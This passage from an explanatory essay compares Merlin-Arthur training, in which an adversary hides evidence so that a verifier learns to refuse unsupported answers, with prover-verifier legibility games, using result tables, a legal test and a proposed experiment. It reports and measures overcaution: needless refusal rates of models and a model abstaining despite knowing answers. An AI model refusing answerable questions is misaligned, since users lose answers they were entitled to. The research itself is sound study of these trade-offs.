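Another term allows for a Morgana that is weaker than Merlin. The researchers assume that the two are equally strong. Parcalabescu reports that the sentences Merlin and Morgana choose closely match those found by exhaustive search, and argues that a weak Morgana could only make the score too low. That is true if Morgana fails to hide the evidence and the test accepts only refusals, because Arthur's correct answer then counts as a failure. But if Morgana hides the evidence and overlooks a more deceptive selection, the test misses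 errors and the score is too high.

The bound is also an average over a test set, so it can't certify a particular answer, although Parcalabescu suggests it can. The main version of the score covers only questions that Arthur gets right from the complete text, so a model could score well and still answer few questions. The paper calls the share of questions covered "model coverage", but this is Arthur's accuracy on the complete text.

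The bound also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because Morgana hides text but never inserts false statements. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) found that small models abstained reliably when evidence was missing, but answered 41.6% of the questions when a passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, despite instructions to abstain when unsure of the evidence. A check for conflicts cut that rate to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers.

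### Results on three datasets

Deiseroth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B for 200 steps each. SQuAD 2.0 contains both answerable and unanswerable questions about single passages. Answering HotpotQA questions requires several facts, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions with noisier documents.

Each cell below gives percentages for the original model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model after Merlin-Arthur training, in that order. For each model, the last two columns cover only the questions it answered correctly from the unaltered text.

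| | Accuracy, unaltered text | Right answers, Merlin's text | No wrong answer, Morgana's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Llama 1B | 31 / 74 / 72 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 89 / 84 / 96 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3B | 48 / 79 / 80 | 98 / 99 / 97 | 83 / 78 / 97 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen 4B | 46 / 81 / 80 | 97 / 99 / 95 | 92 / 84 / 98 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 1B | 51 / 80 / 83 | 93 / 98 / 90 | 35 / 26 / 90 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3B | 61 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 94 | 51 / 28 / 92 |
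| HotpotQA, Qwen 4B | 44 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 93 | 39 / 24 / 92 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 1B | 27 / 59 / 57 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 95 / 91 / 91 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | 43 / 60 / 63 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 62 / 95 / 93 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 4B | 37 / 62 / 62 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 91 / 92 / 85 |

Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within 3 points of ordinary fine-tuning in all nine comparisons. It was slightly lower in three of them, two of which involved the smallest model. Llama 3B was more accurate than Llama 1B on every dataset, but Qwen 4B did no better than Llama 3B.

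The effect against Morgana varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, Merlin-Arthur training cut wrong answers by 41–55 points compared with the original models. The reduction was even larger compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which had made the models guess more often, probably because every HotpotQA training question has an answer. On SQuAD, wrong answers fell by only 6–14 points compared with the original models. On TriviaQA, they fell by 31 points for Llama 3B but rose by 4 and 6 points for the other two models, and Merlin-Arthur training never did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

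The paper's first version, from December 2025, claimed reductions of 40–70 points across datasets compared with the original models. The table comes from a later revision and shows reductions of that size only on HotpotQA. The claim and the table may cover different questions, since the table excludes questions that a model answered incorrectly when given the full text.

That exclusion also makes the comparison with the original models uneven. Llama 1B got 31% of SQuAD questions right before training and 72% afterwards, so its "before" figure covers fewer and probably easier questions. On TriviaQA, the original models may also have done well against Morgana by answering from memory, which this test accepts.

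Parcalabescu's newer results come from the stricter test, run on five datasets with models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the evidence was insufficient, wrong answers fell by up to 35 points compared with the original models and by 18–20 points compared with ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered text again stayed the same. These figures are probably a better guide to the method's benefit, since a remembered answer no longer counts as a success.

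### Where coverage fell

Coverage could change even if accuracy doesn't, because a model that makes fewer errors may also refuse more questions. The paper's main table doesn't list refusal rates, but its training charts show the total refusal rate settling near each dataset's actual share of unanswerable questions, which is zero for HotpotQA.

A model that refuses as many questions as are unanswerable may still refuse the wrong ones. If 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a model could refuse 30 questions, ten of them answerable. On HotpotQA, however, every question is answerable, so the share of needless refusals can't exceed the share of questions the model didn't get right, which was 17% for the 1B model and 14% for each of the larger two.

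The table shows the clearest sign of lost coverage on Merlin's text. On HotpotQA, the share of right answers was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning by 8 points for the 1B model, 5 for the 3B model and 6 for Qwen. On SQuAD, it was lower by 2 points for the 3B model and 4 for Qwen. Some of these failures may be wrong answers rather than refusals. Others may be justified refusals, since Merlin hides 60% of the sentences and can remove a fact needed to answer the question.

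A pessimistic assumption is that all of the 1B model's extra failures on HotpotQA were needless refusals. In that case, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the training loses 8 right answers per 100 questions that have evidence and avoids 64 wrong answers per 100 questions that lack it. If questions with and without evidence are equally common, the training is worthwhile when k, the relative harm of a wrong answer, exceeds about 0.13. If only one question in 20 lacks evidence, k has to exceed about 2.4.

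A small legal test shows a more definite loss. In August 2026, Parcalabescu's team asked six models 100 questions about whether a German pipeline project met particular legal conditions. The case file answered 78 and left 22 open. An internal 30-billion-parameter model recognized 20 of the 22 as open after Merlin-Arthur training, compared with 11 without it. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each recognized 16, and Claude Opus 5 recognized 6.

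The Merlin-Arthur model gave only 5 wrong verdicts in all, but it must also have refused at least ten questions that the file did answer. Opus 4.8 gave 15 wrong verdicts, so at most 85 of its responses were right. It was still the most accurate of the six, which means that the Merlin-Arthur model was right at most 85 times too. With 5 wrong verdicts, that leaves at least ten needless refusals, or 13% of the 78 answerable questions. (This assumes that correct refusals count towards accuracy.)

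All the questions came from one project, and each model answered once. The lead over the three models that recognized 16 could easily be chance, though the gap between 20 and 11 is harder to explain by chance.

Reporting needless refusals separately would make such losses visible. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) does so, with average rates of 26% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4 was also very good at abstaining when it should, so its caution led to both correct and needless refusals.

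### Errors in mathematics, silence with documents

In OpenAI's game, the user receives the prover's solution, and the prover must answer every problem. Getting 20 fewer right answers per 100 problems therefore means getting 20 more wrong ones. With Merlin-Arthur training, the user receives the verifier's answer, and the verifier may refuse, so a drop in right answers can lead to more refusals rather than more wrong answers.

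A refusal does less damage than a wrong answer if wrong answers are harmful. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, then turning 20 right answers into refusals loses 20 points. Turning them into wrong answers loses 20(1 + k) points, which is 40 when k is 1.

The prover-verifier game in mathematics rewards solutions that are easy to check. Merlin-Arthur training makes the model depend more on its retrieved documents but doesn't reward it for quoting or citing them, so its answers may be no easier for the reader to verify than before.

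### Rewriting a solution or finding a source

A correct solution to a mathematics problem can usually be made checkable after it is written, because the problem contains everything needed to derive the answer. Kim and Lee's translator, which rewrote finished solutions, depended on this.

In other cases the evidence is missing, as with one legal question about whether the pipeline project qualified for an exemption from nature-protection rules. The file contained a promise of further applications if they proved necessary and a reference to a general public interest in hydrogen pipelines, but nothing in it established that this exemption was needed. A model could rewrite those passages into a persuasive case, but that wouldn't supply the missing fact. Parcalabescu points out that a better search wouldn't find it either, because the authorities had not yet made the relevant decision.

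In mathematics, the main limit is the verifier's skill. A weak verifier may be unable to follow a correct and complete solution that a stronger one might accept.

With documents, retrieval limits how many questions a model can answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a small model that had to answer only from retrieved text. The model abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic documents, though it knew many of the answers. Even a perfect judge of evidence would have refused in those runs. The model also scored higher with no documents than with good ones.

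Better retrieval can raise the limit. Deiseroth and colleagues trained a search model, using Merlin's texts as examples of useful documents and Morgana's as examples of misleading ones. The model ranked the right document first 3–8 percentage points more often than it did after ordinary training. But they had deliberately weakened the model beforehand, because it was already close to perfect on these datasets, so a full-strength one may gain less.

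Verifier skill still matters below that limit, as the needless deletions in conformal filtering showed.

### Why the percentages cannot be subtracted

The best-known figures from the two lines of research have different baselines and count different things:

| | Legibility tax | Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The same model trained for correctness alone | The original model |
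| Tested on | Complete school problems | Texts with decisive sentences hidden |
| Counts | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
| Size | 20 points | From 55 points fewer to 6 points more |

Subtracting 20 from 55 would be meaningless because one figure measures right answers lost on ordinary problems and the other measures wrong answers avoided on altered texts.

The closest equivalent to the legibility tax is the difference in accuracy on unaltered text between Merlin-Arthur training and ordinary fine-tuning. With Merlin-Arthur training, accuracy was between 2 points lower and 3 points higher. But every model, including the original and the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, was prompted to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise refuse. The comparison therefore measures the effect of training a model to follow that rule more reliably, and leaves out any accuracy or coverage already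 lost to the rule itself.

### Measuring both costs on one scale

A fair comparison would use questions that need both evidence and reasoning, such as how much two adults and three children would pay at a pool that charges £6 for adults and £3 for children. The researchers would invent the pools and prices so that no model could answer from memory. They would leave a necessary price out of some price lists, and they would know exactly which questions a perfect judge could answer.

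Researchers would then train four copies of one model on the same questions with the same amount of compute. The first would learn only to give correct answers. The second would also get Merlin-Arthur training. The third would play the mathematics game, writing out its calculation for a small verifier, and the fourth would combine the two methods. *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes a general framework for such games, which could help keep the setups comparable.

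All four copies could refuse to answer and would face the same penalty k for wrong answers in training and testing. The table shows invented results for three of the copies, assuming 80 of 100 questions had sufficient evidence.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 72 | 18 | 10 | 54 |
| With evidence training | 68 | 6 | 26 | 62 |
| With checkable solutions | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

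In this example, evidence training loses 4 right answers but avoids 12 wrong ones, for a net gain of 8 points. Checkable solutions lose 14 points. Both effects are in the same unit, and the researchers could recalculate them for any value of k.

A second run would forbid refusals. If the model with evidence training then correctly answered as many questions with sufficient evidence as the first copy did, its earlier loss would have come from refusing questions it could answer. If the model trained to write checkable solutions still got fewer problems right, it would have become worse either at solving them or at solving and explaining them together. Having one model solve the problems and another rewrite the solutions in checkable form would show which.

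People would also have to check the answers within a time limit, using the price list and any working shown. An answer they rejected would score 0, even if it was correct. Without this step, the experiment would measure the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable, but not the benefit of easier checking. The step would also let researchers compare models whose answers people find equally easy to check.
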